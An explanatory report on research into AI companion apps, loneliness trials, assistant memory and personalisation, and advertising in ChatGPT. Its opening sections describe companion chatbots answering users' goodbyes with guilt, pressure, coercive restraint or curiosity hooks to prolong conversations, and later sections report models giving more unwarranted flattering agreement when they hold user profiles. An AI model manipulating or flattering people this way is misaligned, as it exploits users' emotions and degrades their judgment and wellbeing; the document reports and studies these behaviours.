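Companion apps offer chatbots as friends, romantic partners or confidants. According to the review *Human 2.0?*, their users spend nearly four times as long with them as users of chatbots such as ChatGPT do. The apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, so many of them have a reason to prolong conversations. Users often signal when they are about to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found that users said goodbye in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in two other datasets. Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations.

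Researchers collected 200 farewells from each of six popular companion apps to see how the apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with the chatbot before saying goodbye. Two of the researchers classified the replies and judged 37.4% of those from five of the apps to be emotionally manipulative. They found no manipulative replies from the sixth, Flourish, a wellbeing app that operates as a public benefit corporation. The paper's summary gives 37% as the share for all 1,200 farewells, but the correct figure is 31%.

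De Freitas and colleagues then tested five of the six tactics on people. In the main experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with an AI companion built for the study, said goodbye and received either a neutral or a manipulative reply. They could then leave immediately or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from a fictional app and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using it.

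| Tactic | What the chatbot does | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time spent after the goodbye | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | gives a neutral reply | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Premature exit | suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | implies that leaving will hurt it | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Pressure to respond | demands an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
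| Fear of missing out | hints at something worth staying for | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Coercive restraint | writes as if holding the user back | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | carries on as before | 3% | not tested | not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics. Every tactic in the experiment kept people longer than the neutral reply. The hint that the chatbot had one more thing to say worked best, raising the average number of further messages from 0.23 to 3.6. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, it worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen.

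The hint made people curious and the other tactics made some of them angry, but enjoyment wasn't why they stayed. Among 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative message, about 75% repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% replied politely. Polite replies outnumbered openly negative ones under every tactic, even coercive restraint (44% to 33%). One participant subjected to that tactic offered to come back after eight that evening.

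The clingy and coercive messages also made people more inclined to quit the app, warn others about it and say the company deserved to be sued, which matters to an industry already facing lawsuits over harm to users. The hint produced no measurable backlash, although people recognised it as manipulative. A company that ran an A/B test on time spent and cancellations would probably choose the hint, since it held people longest and seemed to have no downside.

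But the extra time is worth very little on its own. Under the advertising prices above, 82 extra seconds at each of 30 goodbyes a month would add about 41 minutes of use and 20 cents of margin. The company would lose that gain if monthly departures rose from 10% to just over 10.3%. These tactics make commercial sense mainly if they also bring people back, which the experiments didn't measure. The participants were also paid to talk to a chatbot they had just started using, and someone who has been attached to a companion for a year might react differently.

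De Freitas and colleagues, who audited the apps, don't know whether the messages came from developers' instructions or from training. Advertising doesn't seem to be the main cause, because the apps with advertisements didn't all apply the most pressure. PolyBuzz and Talkie had the highest rates, at 59% and 57%, but Chai also carried advertisements and had a rate of only 13.5%, below the ad-free Replika (31%) and Character.AI (26.5%). Some of the clinginess may come from the characters, many of which users write themselves. Training can also affect farewells in ways nobody planned, as when Meta rewarded heart reactions and its assistant began saying goodbye too often.

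### Heavy use and wellbeing

Lonely people may seek out chatbots, and chatbots may also make people lonelier. Folk and Dunn (2026) found signs of both in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, a year-long survey of more than 2,000 adults in four countries. Only the first effect remained when they used a broader measure of social connection, and they urge caution about their results. Randomised trials are better evidence because they assign chatbot use by chance.

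In the largest study, which is French, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days (*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*). Compared with people who carried on as usual, this group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, puts the number of participants at 12,365 and reports that this group nevertheless rated their AI conversations as more pleasant than the control group did.

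The researchers had planned for a sample large enough to detect changes as small as about 0.06 standard deviations, so the harm may be real but slight. The trial also had people take up a habit they hadn't chosen, so its results may not apply to people who use a chatbot because they want to.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, had 625 regular ChatGPT users give up AI assistants, half for two weeks and the rest for one day. Most had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. Compared with the one-day break, the two-week break reduced loneliness by about 0.10 standard deviations and increased in-person social contact. Some participants described asking family or colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from AI. Mood, general wellbeing and hours worked didn't clearly change.

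The benefit of stopping was unrelated to how long people said they used AI each day, but it was larger for people with the oldest accounts. If hours of use caused the harm, the heaviest users should have gained most from stopping. The result therefore counts against treating time spent as a measure of harm, although people often misjudge their own usage. The study also accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which excluded those who valued it most. More people dropped out of the one-day group than the two-week group (26% against 14%), and the researchers had to adjust for this.

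How an assistant behaves may matter more than how long people use it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions warm and eager for a relationship and others cool and formal. Participants initially rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but the gap shrank to 4 points by the twentieth session. Participants never found the warm versions more helpful, but those who had used them were sadder when conversations ended and keener to seek AI companionship in future.

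Kirk and colleagues describe this as a gap between liking and wanting, and compare it with mild forms of dependence. The warm versions had no measurable effect on emotional or social health. They also report that 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. That is below the 28% expected if the two changes were unrelated, since wanting rose for about 68% of participants and liking fell for about 41%. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cool one, about one more showed the pattern.

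Flattery produces a similar split between what people choose and how they fare. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 participants. People felt better understood by a flattering assistant than by a neutral one and rated its conversations as more helpful. But they became slightly less satisfied with their social lives, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, even though they spent no less time with other people. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried flattering, neutral and challenging assistants, and 55% wanted to continue with the flattering one. A company that followed users' preferences would release the flattering assistant, much as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update.

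Other trials found neither harm nor much help. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes an experiment in which 296 new university students texted another student, talked to a supportive chatbot or wrote a one-sentence diary entry every day for two weeks. Only texting a person reduced loneliness, and the chatbot did no better than the diary. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 people either talked to Replika or played word games. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), Replika had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships after 21 days, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming.

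None of these trials assigned anyone to several hours of use a day, so the evidence on very heavy use is observational. Among the 439 Character.AI users who answered Zhang and colleagues' second survey, sustained heavy users had lower wellbeing and spent less time with other people. The statistical links were small, and the survey measured chatbot use and social contact at the same time, so either could have come first. The trials make it fairly likely that regular personal conversations with AI don't relieve loneliness for most people and may slightly worsen it, but they don't show that an extra hour of ordinary use does harm.

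### The case that people return because AI helps

A simpler explanation for return visits is that the product works. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which practical guidance, looking for information and writing made up about 77% of use, and relationships and personal reflection only 1.9% of messages. Someone who returns every day to have letters corrected is probably no more hooked than someone who uses a calculator daily. For this kind of use, the return rate seems a reasonable but imperfect sign of value.

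There is also evidence that companions help people. De Freitas and colleagues cite their earlier research, in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot in which loneliness fell among nearly 1,000 older adults who talked to a chatbot, though this doesn't prove that the chatbot caused the fall. According to *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, a large Japanese study found that companion use was associated with higher wellbeing, most strongly among very lonely people. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for people with few social ties who seek emotional support from companions. Surveys of people who chose to use companions are unlikely to resolve this disagreement.

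Interviews give a better idea of why people continue. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. Eight also kept diaries for four weeks. Most had started using chatbots for work or study and drifted into personal matters, often without noticing. They valued a listener that was cheap, immediately available and didn't judge them. One couldn't pay $200 for therapy and found even a reduced rate too expensive, while others didn't want to burden their friends.

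Many users also worried about dependence, privacy and hearing only their own side of an argument, but kept using the chatbots. They came back because the chatbots helped them, but also because they had nothing better. A chatbot can keep such users without manipulating them, simply because therapy is expensive. Vecchione and colleagues argue that companies design these systems for engagement instead of wellbeing. That may be true, but interviews with users can't establish what companies optimise for.

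Competition could favour helpfulness in the long run. People in Kirk and colleagues' trial liked the cool, formal versions more as the weeks passed, so a company that tested its assistant for a month would see much less advantage in warmth than one that tested it for a day. A subscription seller has good reason to run the longer test, because its profit depends on customers who are still paying a year later. The maker of an app that users typically leave within weeks has much less reason to run it.

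### Measurements that could tell the two apart

Asking people how much they value a product doesn't show whether it is good for them. Fréget and colleagues' *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026) included a question about how many euros participants would want for giving up AI for a week. They predicted that this price could rise if AI supported people, but also if it encouraged them to brood over their problems. A high price, like a high rate of users coming back, shows only that people want the product.

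More useful measurements compare what people want with what happens to them.

| Measurement | If the product helps | If it only holds people |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly assigned break of several weeks | users end up worse off | users end up no worse off, or better |
| Enjoyment, helpfulness and wish to continue, tracked over months | all three stay high | the wish to continue grows while the others fall |
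| Time spent after a goodbye | users later say it was worth it | users say they had wanted to leave |
| Results outside the product, such as exam marks or meals with friends | they improve | they stay the same or get worse |

No single row is conclusive. A break can hurt at first simply because it disrupts a routine, and it can seem beneficial if the study doesn't measure what people failed to get done. Zhao and colleagues, for example, recorded how many hours participants worked but not how much they produced. Someone with no other support may also do worse without a chatbot, even if it is a poor substitute for a therapist.

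AI companies could run most of these tests more cheaply than universities because they already run A/B tests. A companion app could remove manipulative goodbyes for a random tenth of its users and survey both groups after three months. If the users without those goodbyes were less lonely and no more likely to cancel, the goodbyes had only been taking up users' time. OpenAI has pledged not to optimise ChatGPT for time spent, but that pledge does not cover return visits, which can be misleading in the same way. The test for the student is an exam taken without the assistant, and the test for the worker with the unattended agent is how much of the agent's output the worker uses, compared with the bill.

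## Why companies want assistants that remember their users

An assistant that remembers its users can give them better answers, which brings them back. They also have more to lose by switching to a rival that knows nothing about them. Both effects come from the same stored facts, so it is hard to tell how much a company's investment in memory helps users and how much it just makes leaving harder.

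### Four kinds of personalisation

Personalisation means changing a system's output according to what it knows about the user. The simplest kind is a setting. Someone who writes in ChatGPT's custom instructions that they are vegetarian gets vegetarian suggestions when they ask for a restaurant. They know what they told the assistant and can delete it.

An assistant that remembers past conversations uses things the user said for other purposes, such as a complaint about last month's steakhouse. Users rarely ask ChatGPT to store these facts. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 stored memories from 80 ChatGPT users and found that users had explicitly requested only 4% of them. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) gives almost the same figure for 7,051 memory updates. Dash and colleagues identified requests by searching for words such as "remember"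 and "store", so they may have missed some indirect ones.

Assistants can also infer traits that users never stated, and users can't correct guesses they don't know about. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, then asked two models to infer each student's political views from the chats. The students judged GPT-4.1 Mini's account of their views at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4's in 45%.

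With targeting, a third party pays for the assistant to use stored information about its users. A restaurant might pay to appear when vegetarians ask where to eat. The assistant may use the same fact as before, but the answer now serves the restaurant's goals as well as the diner's.

### How a remembered fact changes an answer

A company doesn't need to retrain its model for each user. It can change what the model reads before answering:

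1. During a conversation, or later in the background, software picks out facts about the user and writes them down as short notes.
2. The company stores the notes with the user's account, outside the model.
3. When the user sends a new message, software selects the notes that seem relevant.
4. It adds them as ordinary text to the model's input, next to the company's standing instructions and the user's message.
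5. The model writes its answer from all of this text.

A language model gives each possible answer a probability that depends on its entire input. If q is the question and m is the stored notes, the model's answer follows P(answer | q) without memory and P(answer | m, q) with it. The model is the same in both cases. When someone asks for dinner ideas, a note that they are vegetarian makes lentils more likely and steak less likely than they would be without the note.

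Giving a model a page of notes about each user is a cheap way to personalise it, because one general-purpose model can serve everyone. The model has to process the notes every time, so at Claude Opus 5's input price of $5 per million tokens, a 1,000-token profile adds half a cent to each message.

OpenAI likens information from past chats to custom instructions, because ChatGPT may add either to a new conversation. When the company launched memory in April 2024, ChatGPT saved facts mostly after a strong cue such as "remember". OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the system that began to replace it in June 2026. A background process now combines many conversations into one summary and keeps it current, for example by later changing a note that the user is going to Singapore in July to say that they went.

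The newer system makes it harder for users to see what the assistant knows. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, its sources can include files and connected apps such as Gmail, and the summary users can read doesn't contain everything ChatGPT may use. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory made from it. Users can turn memory off, or open a temporary chat that doesn't use or create memories.

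### What the company gains and what the user gains

The most obvious reason to build memory is that it can improve answers. In one of OpenAI's examples, an underwater photographer asks what to buy so that the camera can control the flash automatically. Without memory, ChatGPT explains the types of equipment and leaves the user to check what fits. With memory, it names a trigger for the user's camera and housing, and warns that probably no single trigger will work fully with both of the user's brands of flash. OpenAI chose the example to promote the feature, but the benefit is real, since someone with a long illness or a two-year building project would otherwise have to explain the background repeatedly. If users need fewer messages, a company that charges a flat subscription also spends less on answering them while earning the same revenue.

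Memory can also supply data for improving the product. If a user asks for help with a letter to their landlord and returns a month later to say that the landlord rejected it, a company that can connect the two conversations learns something about the quality of the first answer. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user turns this off. By default, it doesn't train on content from business accounts.

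Stored facts can also make advertising more valuable, because a camera shop will pay more to reach someone who is choosing a camera. The last reason is the switching cost, which is the money, time or stored information a user loses by moving to a rival.

Better answers benefit the user directly. Data used to improve the assistant benefits users as a group, but each user bears the privacy risk of their own records. More precise advertising benefits the user only when the advertised product suits them better than what they would otherwise have found. A switching cost by itself benefits only the company.

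### Switching costs and moving a memory

OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* tells users, "The more you use ChatGPT, the more useful it becomes." If that is true, a long-standing user has more to lose by leaving. Suppose a user would need five hours to give a new assistant all the information the old one has stored, and values their time at $20 an hour. Switching then costs $100. A rival worth $5 a month more to this user would take 20 months to make up for that, so the original company can offer a somewhat worse product, or charge a little more, and still keep the customer.

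If the user can export the memory and needs only one hour to correct it, moving costs $20, which the better assistant repays in four months. The user still gets the full benefit of being remembered, but the original company has to keep earning their business. The company with the most users therefore has the least incentive to make export easy, while a challenger has a strong incentive to build a good import tool.

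Users can crudely export their memories without a special tool by asking ChatGPT what it remembers and pasting the answer into another assistant's settings. That answer may omit things, so the original conversations are a more complete source. Participants in Dash and colleagues' study had obtained their conversations under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which entitles people to a copy of their personal data. The researchers then taught openly available models to write memories from those conversations, and the results were about 60% similar in meaning to ChatGPT's own.

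A rival could therefore probably rebuild a good part of a memory from exported chats. The 60% figure doesn't measure how useful the rebuilt memory would be, since it might work just as well with different wording but could be dangerous if it omitted an allergy. Information from connected apps is easier to move, because the user can connect the same email account to the new assistant if it supports that.

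Easy export also carries a risk, because a dishonest app can easily request the same file that a user would give to a rival. Dash and colleagues found personal data, as the GDPR defines it, in 28% of memories, and specially protected data such as health information in 7%. About half of the memories contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure.

The economic argument for switching costs is sound, but the size of their effect in this market is uncertain. The studies of memory described here didn't measure how many people stay with an assistant because it remembers them. A company could find out by giving a random group of users an easy way to export what the assistant remembers, then comparing how many of them leave with how many other users do.

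### Five days with a personalised assistant

The most thorough experiment on how an assistant's memory affects its users comes from Google DeepMind, part of the company that sells the Gemini assistant. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), participants talked to an AI model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days, on assigned topics such as setting boundaries and planning a difficult conversation. Of the 1,107 people who completed the first session, 999 finished all five, and the analysis covers 992 of them.

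All participants first filled in a long survey about their personality, values, politics, health, work and recent life events. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three assistants. The survey-based assistant received a summary of the person's answers, and the conversation-based one received a growing summary of the previous days' chats. The unpersonalised assistant received neither. The researchers instructed both personalised assistants to work in relevant details subtly and not to state directly that they had a summary.

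Participants rated the assistant after every session and answered further questions before and after the study. They also took a test of over-reliance in which they listed uses for a paperclip, believing they would earn money for each physically possible one. The assistant suggested uses, some of them impossible.

| Measure | Change over the study, all groups together | Effect of personalisation |
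|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the assistant | rose | none found |
| Competence and usefulness of the assistant | rose | none found |
| Appropriateness of its answers | no change | none found |
| Willingness to act on its advice | rose | lower at first in both groups; the survey-based group partly caught up |
| How deep or intimate the conversation felt | rose | none found |
| Personal details shared, counted in the chats | rose | rose faster with conversation memory |
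| Impossible paperclip uses accepted | measured once | none found |
| Plausible paperclip uses accepted | measured once | more with conversation memory |
| Belief that seeking advice from AI is acceptable | rose | ended lower in both groups |
| Belief that seeking emotional care from AI is acceptable | rose | ended lower with conversation memory |
| Belief that friendship with AI, or sharing intimate details with it, is acceptable | rose | none found |
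| Regret, creepiness and liking for the assistant | measured once | none found |

Personalisation also had no effect on how comfortable people were asking the chatbot for advice, or on their confidence in solving their own problems. They did notice it, rating the personalised assistants 0.8 to 0.9 points higher on a seven-point scale for knowing them and tailoring answers to them. A figure caption in the paper suggests that survey-based personalisation may increase regret and that conversation memory reduces creepiness, but neither difference was statistically significant.

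After five days, participants in the unpersonalised and conversation-based groups had become less comfortable seeking advice from humans. The survey-based group showed no such drop for friends and experts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an assistant working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine, so people are less likely to treat it as a substitute for a person. This explanation is a guess, and the difference for friends was only marginal.

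Personalised advice was less welcome at first, by 0.3 to 0.4 points out of seven. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it intrusive when an assistant seems to know them too soon. That can't explain the result in the conversation-based group, whose assistant had nothing to remember on the first day. The researchers acknowledge in a note that the extra instructions may have caused the difference.

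Only one planned comparison between groups, on comfort with experts, remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The results on shared details, plausible suggestions, attitudes to AI and willingness to act on advice were exploratory and uncorrected, so a few may be due to chance. Akbulut and colleagues designed the study to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller ones.

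These results give little support to the idea that memory quickly creates a bond. They also give little support to the commercial case, because people found the personalised assistants no more useful. Memory probably matters less in a conversation about boundaries than in choosing camera equipment. Participants were also paid to return every day, so the study can't show whether memory keeps customers. In Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, some assistants also had access to earlier chats. Akbulut and colleagues report that this access didn't make the assistants more appealing, but that people came to see them more as friends than as tools.

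### Assistants that share the user's opinions

An assistant can also adapt by taking on the user's views or manner. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, first released in November 2025, tested both with 1,000 British adults. Each person spent three to five minutes discussing a topic, such as space exploration or higher taxes for the rich, with a version of GPT-5. The researchers randomly instructed the model to argue for or against the topic and to be extroverted or introverted, so it matched some people and not others.

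People rated a model that shared their opinion as more competent, trustworthy, warm and persuasive, and were more satisfied with it. The correlations were modest, mostly between 0.15 and 0.3. Matching the model's personality to the user's had little effect, and none in the direction Eder and colleagues expected. Introverts and extroverts liked the extroverted model equally, but introverts rated the introverted model lower than extroverts did. Introverts may have found it hard to keep a conversation going with a reserved partner.

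People's opinions changed more after a conversation with a model that disagreed with them, even though that was not the model they found persuasive. Part of this may be a statistical effect, because people who give strong answers in one survey tend to give milder ones in the next, whatever happens in between. People who already agree with a model also have less reason to change their opinions.

A company that tested for user satisfaction would have a reason to make its assistant share each user's opinions, but hardly any reason to make it match their personality. However, Eder and colleagues studied conversations that lasted only a few minutes, and didn't measure whether people would come back to a model that agreed with them or pay for it.

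### Whether personal flattery persuades more

Du, Xie and colleagues propose in *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) that flattery does more harm when it is personal. In their example, a user wants to put all their retirement savings into one cryptocurrency. They argue that an assistant that calls this a great idea offers only shallow approval, but one that adds "especially given your expertise in finance" makes the user more confident. The argument is plausible, but the example is invented and the paper reports no experiment.

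There is good evidence that models flatter users more when they know something about them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on questions from invented users whose claims or opinions called for some pushback. Placing a profile of the user just before the question raised the rate of unwarranted agreement in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The researchers wrote the questions to invite agreement, so these figures don't show how often models flatter users in ordinary use.

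Jain and colleagues used real chats and found something similar. When the models had a memory profile, flattering agreement in answers about personal dilemmas rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. It didn't clearly change for GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout, so a company can apparently build a model that uses a memory of its user without becoming more flattering.

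*Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports more sycophancy when models use memory systems than when they read the old chats, and traces much of the increase to the step that extracts memories. Perhaps the extracted notes keep what the user believed and drop the reasons for doubting it. But much sycophancy doesn't depend on who is asking. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that in 58% of sycophantic cases, at least three-quarters of the user profiles produced sycophancy on the same question, and that only 5.5% of cases were specific to a few profiles.

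The other claim is that a personal compliment persuades more than a general one, but the closest test found no sign of this. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) asked 407 British adults whether a fictional city should approve the budget experts recommended for the risks of a flood barrier. An assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks. Some versions explained the arguments in terms of the participant's job or hobbies, and some opened with praise such as "Great question" and added emojis.

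The plain assistant lowered people's confidence in the experts most. Adding only personal references or only warmth weakened this effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. The version with both was about as persuasive as the plain one. In every group, 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. The assistant was therefore very influential even when it knew nothing about the user.

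This tested Du and colleagues' proposal only indirectly, because the praise was the same for everyone and the assistant argued against experts instead of endorsing the user's own plan. A direct test would ask people to make a plan with a known flaw, praise it in either general or personal terms, and count how many carried it out. Research on political persuasion is also divided. Yazan and colleagues cite one study in which GPT-4, given personal information about people, persuaded them better than human opponents did, and another with 77,000 participants in which personalisation didn't help.

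For now, the better-supported worry is that memory makes flattery more frequent. A profile can give the model more of the user's opinions to agree with, whether the flattery comes from training on human ratings or from a company's wish to keep its users.

### The comparison with social media

Many fears about personalised assistants come from social media, where feeds learn what each person responds to and may narrow what they see. Eder and colleagues observe that research on personalised AI still relies heavily on comparisons with social media. The comparison is reasonable where the businesses are similar, since both kinds of company can measure use and adjust their product to increase it. But a feed mostly selects what other people have written, while an assistant writes its own answer and can frame an argument for one reader. That might make the assistant more influential than a feed,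 but also easier to challenge, because the user can ask it for the other side.

Jain and colleagues found that a model's explanations of political topics reflected a student's views more closely, by 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale, but only when the model had correctly worked out the student's politics. This shows that an assistant can slant an explanation towards its reader, which is one step towards an echo chamber, but not that anybody's opinions narrowed as a result. The claims that years of personalised answers will shape people's preferences, or separate them into groups that believe different facts, still rest on analogy.

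The benefits also need better measurement. OpenAI tests whether ChatGPT recalls facts about the user, follows their preferences and keeps its information current, and reports improvement in all three. These tests don't measure whether people make better decisions or finish their work sooner. But when a user with a food allergy asks for a recipe, recalling the allergy correctly is most of the benefit.

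## Advertising and commissions inside AI assistants

An AI company that takes money from advertisers or shops has an incentive to serve them as well as its users, even when their interests conflict.

### From last resort to 89 countries

In 2024 Sam Altman said he thought of advertising as "a last resort", according to The State of Brand. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's memory could turn personal details into ads* quotes him that same year on why he liked charging users: "I know I'm not the product". In June 2025 he said OpenAI had no current plans for advertisements, and warned that letting payments affect ChatGPT's answers would destroy trust. But only 6.5% of users paid, according to The State of Brand, which also names executives OpenAI hired from Google and Meta to build an advertising business.

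OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) set out five principles for advertising on 16 January, and the company began testing advertisements in the United States on 9 February. It announced the test in *การทดสอบโฆษณาใน ChatGPT* (2026). A late March update to that announcement reports that the advertisements had no effect on the company's measures of user trust and that users dismissed few of them, but it gives no figures.

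In May OpenAI began letting American businesses buy advertisements directly, and in August it expanded to 31 European countries. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that annualised advertising revenue had reached $1 billion by 31 August. By 21 October the advertisements were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

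A billion dollars in advertising revenue is about 2% of OpenAI's annualised revenue, or roughly a dollar a year for each of ChatGPT's weekly users. The average is higher among users who see advertisements, because in August OpenAI sold them in only about 40 countries and most paying subscribers never saw them. AdExchanger reports that OpenAI has told investors to expect $100 billion from advertising within four years, about twice the company's current annualised revenue from all its products.

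### How ChatGPT chooses an advertisement

When someone on the free plan asks ChatGPT for help planning a new kitchen, its usual model writes the answer and separate software decides whether an advertisement can appear below it. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* rules out advertisements in temporary chats, on accounts that OpenAI identifies as belonging to people under 18, and in conversations about personal health, mental health or politics.

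The advertising software then turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings (lists of numbers that place similar meanings close together) and looks for advertisements that match, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). A language model also reads the conversation and suggests some advertisements. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that this model interprets what the user wants across several messages. Someone who mentioned a small flat before asking about ovens could therefore see an advertisement for a compact oven.

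If the user has personalisation on, the software can also use their earlier reactions to advertisements and, where they allow it, their past chats and stored memories. Without personalisation, it relies on the current chat and basic facts such as general location and language. European law affects the use of personalisation. KIberblick's *ChatGPT-Werbung* (2026) found that OpenAI's European privacy policy requires the user's consent for personalised advertisements but not for ones based on the current chat. OpenAI did not initially offer personalised advertisements in the European Economic Area.

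OpenAI uses an auction to decide which advertisement appears first. It says it weighs relevance and advertisers' bids, among other factors, but doesn't publish a formula. In a common kind of auction, the seller multiplies each bid per click by the estimated chance of a click. If an oven maker bids $2 and its advertisement has a 1% chance of a click, showing it is worth 2 cents to the seller. A kitchen designer who bids $1 with a 3% chance is worth 3 cents and wins. If the user's past chats show that the user wants a designer, and this raises the chance to 5%, the same bid is worth 5 cents. The memory of past chats is therefore worth money to OpenAI even if advertisers never see it.

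OpenAI places the winning advertisement below the answer and labels it. If the user clicks and then buys something, the advertiser can report the sale to OpenAI through a pixel (a small piece of code on the advertiser's website) or a direct data connection. OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) says that advertisers receive only aggregated results and that the sales reports also help OpenAI choose more relevant advertisements.

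### The five principles since January

OpenAI's principles were still in force in October, and their wording had hardly changed.

| Principle | What OpenAI pledged in January 2026 | What had changed by October |
|---|---|---|
| Mission alignment | Advertising serves the mission by making AI more accessible | Expansion from one country to 89 |
| Answer independence | Advertisements don't influence answers, and are separate and labelled | Same pledge; new formats include pictures during image generation and chats with an advertiser's agent |
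| Conversation privacy | Conversations stay private from advertisers, and OpenAI never sells user data | Same pledge; advertisers can now target places and "custom audiences" |
| Choice and control | Users can turn off personalisation, clear their advertising data and always find a way to avoid advertisements | Free users can avoid advertisements if they accept fewer messages and features |
| Long-term value | OpenAI doesn't optimise for time spent, and puts trust before revenue | Same pledge |

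OpenAI has loosened its specific advertising rules more than its principles. In January it planned to show advertisements only to adults who had logged in. Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’* reports that by May advertisers could also reach Americans who hadn't logged in. OpenAI now shows those people only advertisements suitable for all ages, presumably because it knows less about how old they are.

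In February OpenAI said ChatGPT would rank first the advertisement most relevant to the chat, but advertisers' bids now also affect the ranking. It also said it would keep advertisements out of conversations on "sensitive or regulated topics like health", but has since narrowed "health" to "personal health". It now allows some health and finance companies to advertise. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four changes to the rules between March and August.

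OpenAI had presented several of these limits as conditions of a test and said it would expand as its safeguards matured, so loosening them broke no promise. In its February announcement, OpenAI also promised guardrails against narrow targeting. Whether custom audiences are consistent with that promise depends on how small an audience an advertiser can choose, and neither of OpenAI's August announcements gives a minimum size.

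The commentator John Battelle expected such changes from the start. In *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, Battelle (2026) compares the modest launch to those of Google and Facebook, and points out that OpenAI reserved the right to add new formats and ways of buying. He also notes that a company can keep its data from advertisers while using it to target people on the advertisers' behalf, a practice the privacy principle allows.

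Answer independence is the hardest pledge to check. It bars advertisements from influencing answers, but answers can still influence which advertisements appear, because the software reads both sides of the conversation. If ChatGPT answers a question about a noisy flat by offering to compare headphones, it creates a good place for a headphone advertisement. OpenAI could keep its advertisements completely separate and still earn more from a model that steers people towards shopping. It also now has data on which advertisements lead to sales. It can use that data to choose advertisements without breaking the pledge, but using the data in the chat model's reward signal would break it, and outsiders would struggle to detect the breach.

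How advertisers pay affects the pledge on time spent. At first OpenAI charged for each ad shown, which rewards long conversations with many ads. In most campaigns, advertisers now pay per click or aim for sales, so a short conversation that ends in a purchase earns OpenAI more than an extra hour of aimless chat. OpenAI's incentive has probably shifted from keeping people talking to getting them to buy.

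### Zoë Hitzig's forecast

Zoë Hitzig worked at OpenAI for two years, helping to shape how it built and priced its models. She resigned on the day the test began, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports. In an essay for The New York Times, which DT Next republished, she accepts that advertising can be a legitimate source of money and expects its first version to follow OpenAI's principles. Her worry is about later versions:

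1. OpenAI's advertising revenue will grow.
2. The company will come to depend on that revenue.
3. Every rule that limits advertising will then cost it money.
4. OpenAI writes the rules itself, and nobody outside can hold it to them.
5. It will therefore loosen them.

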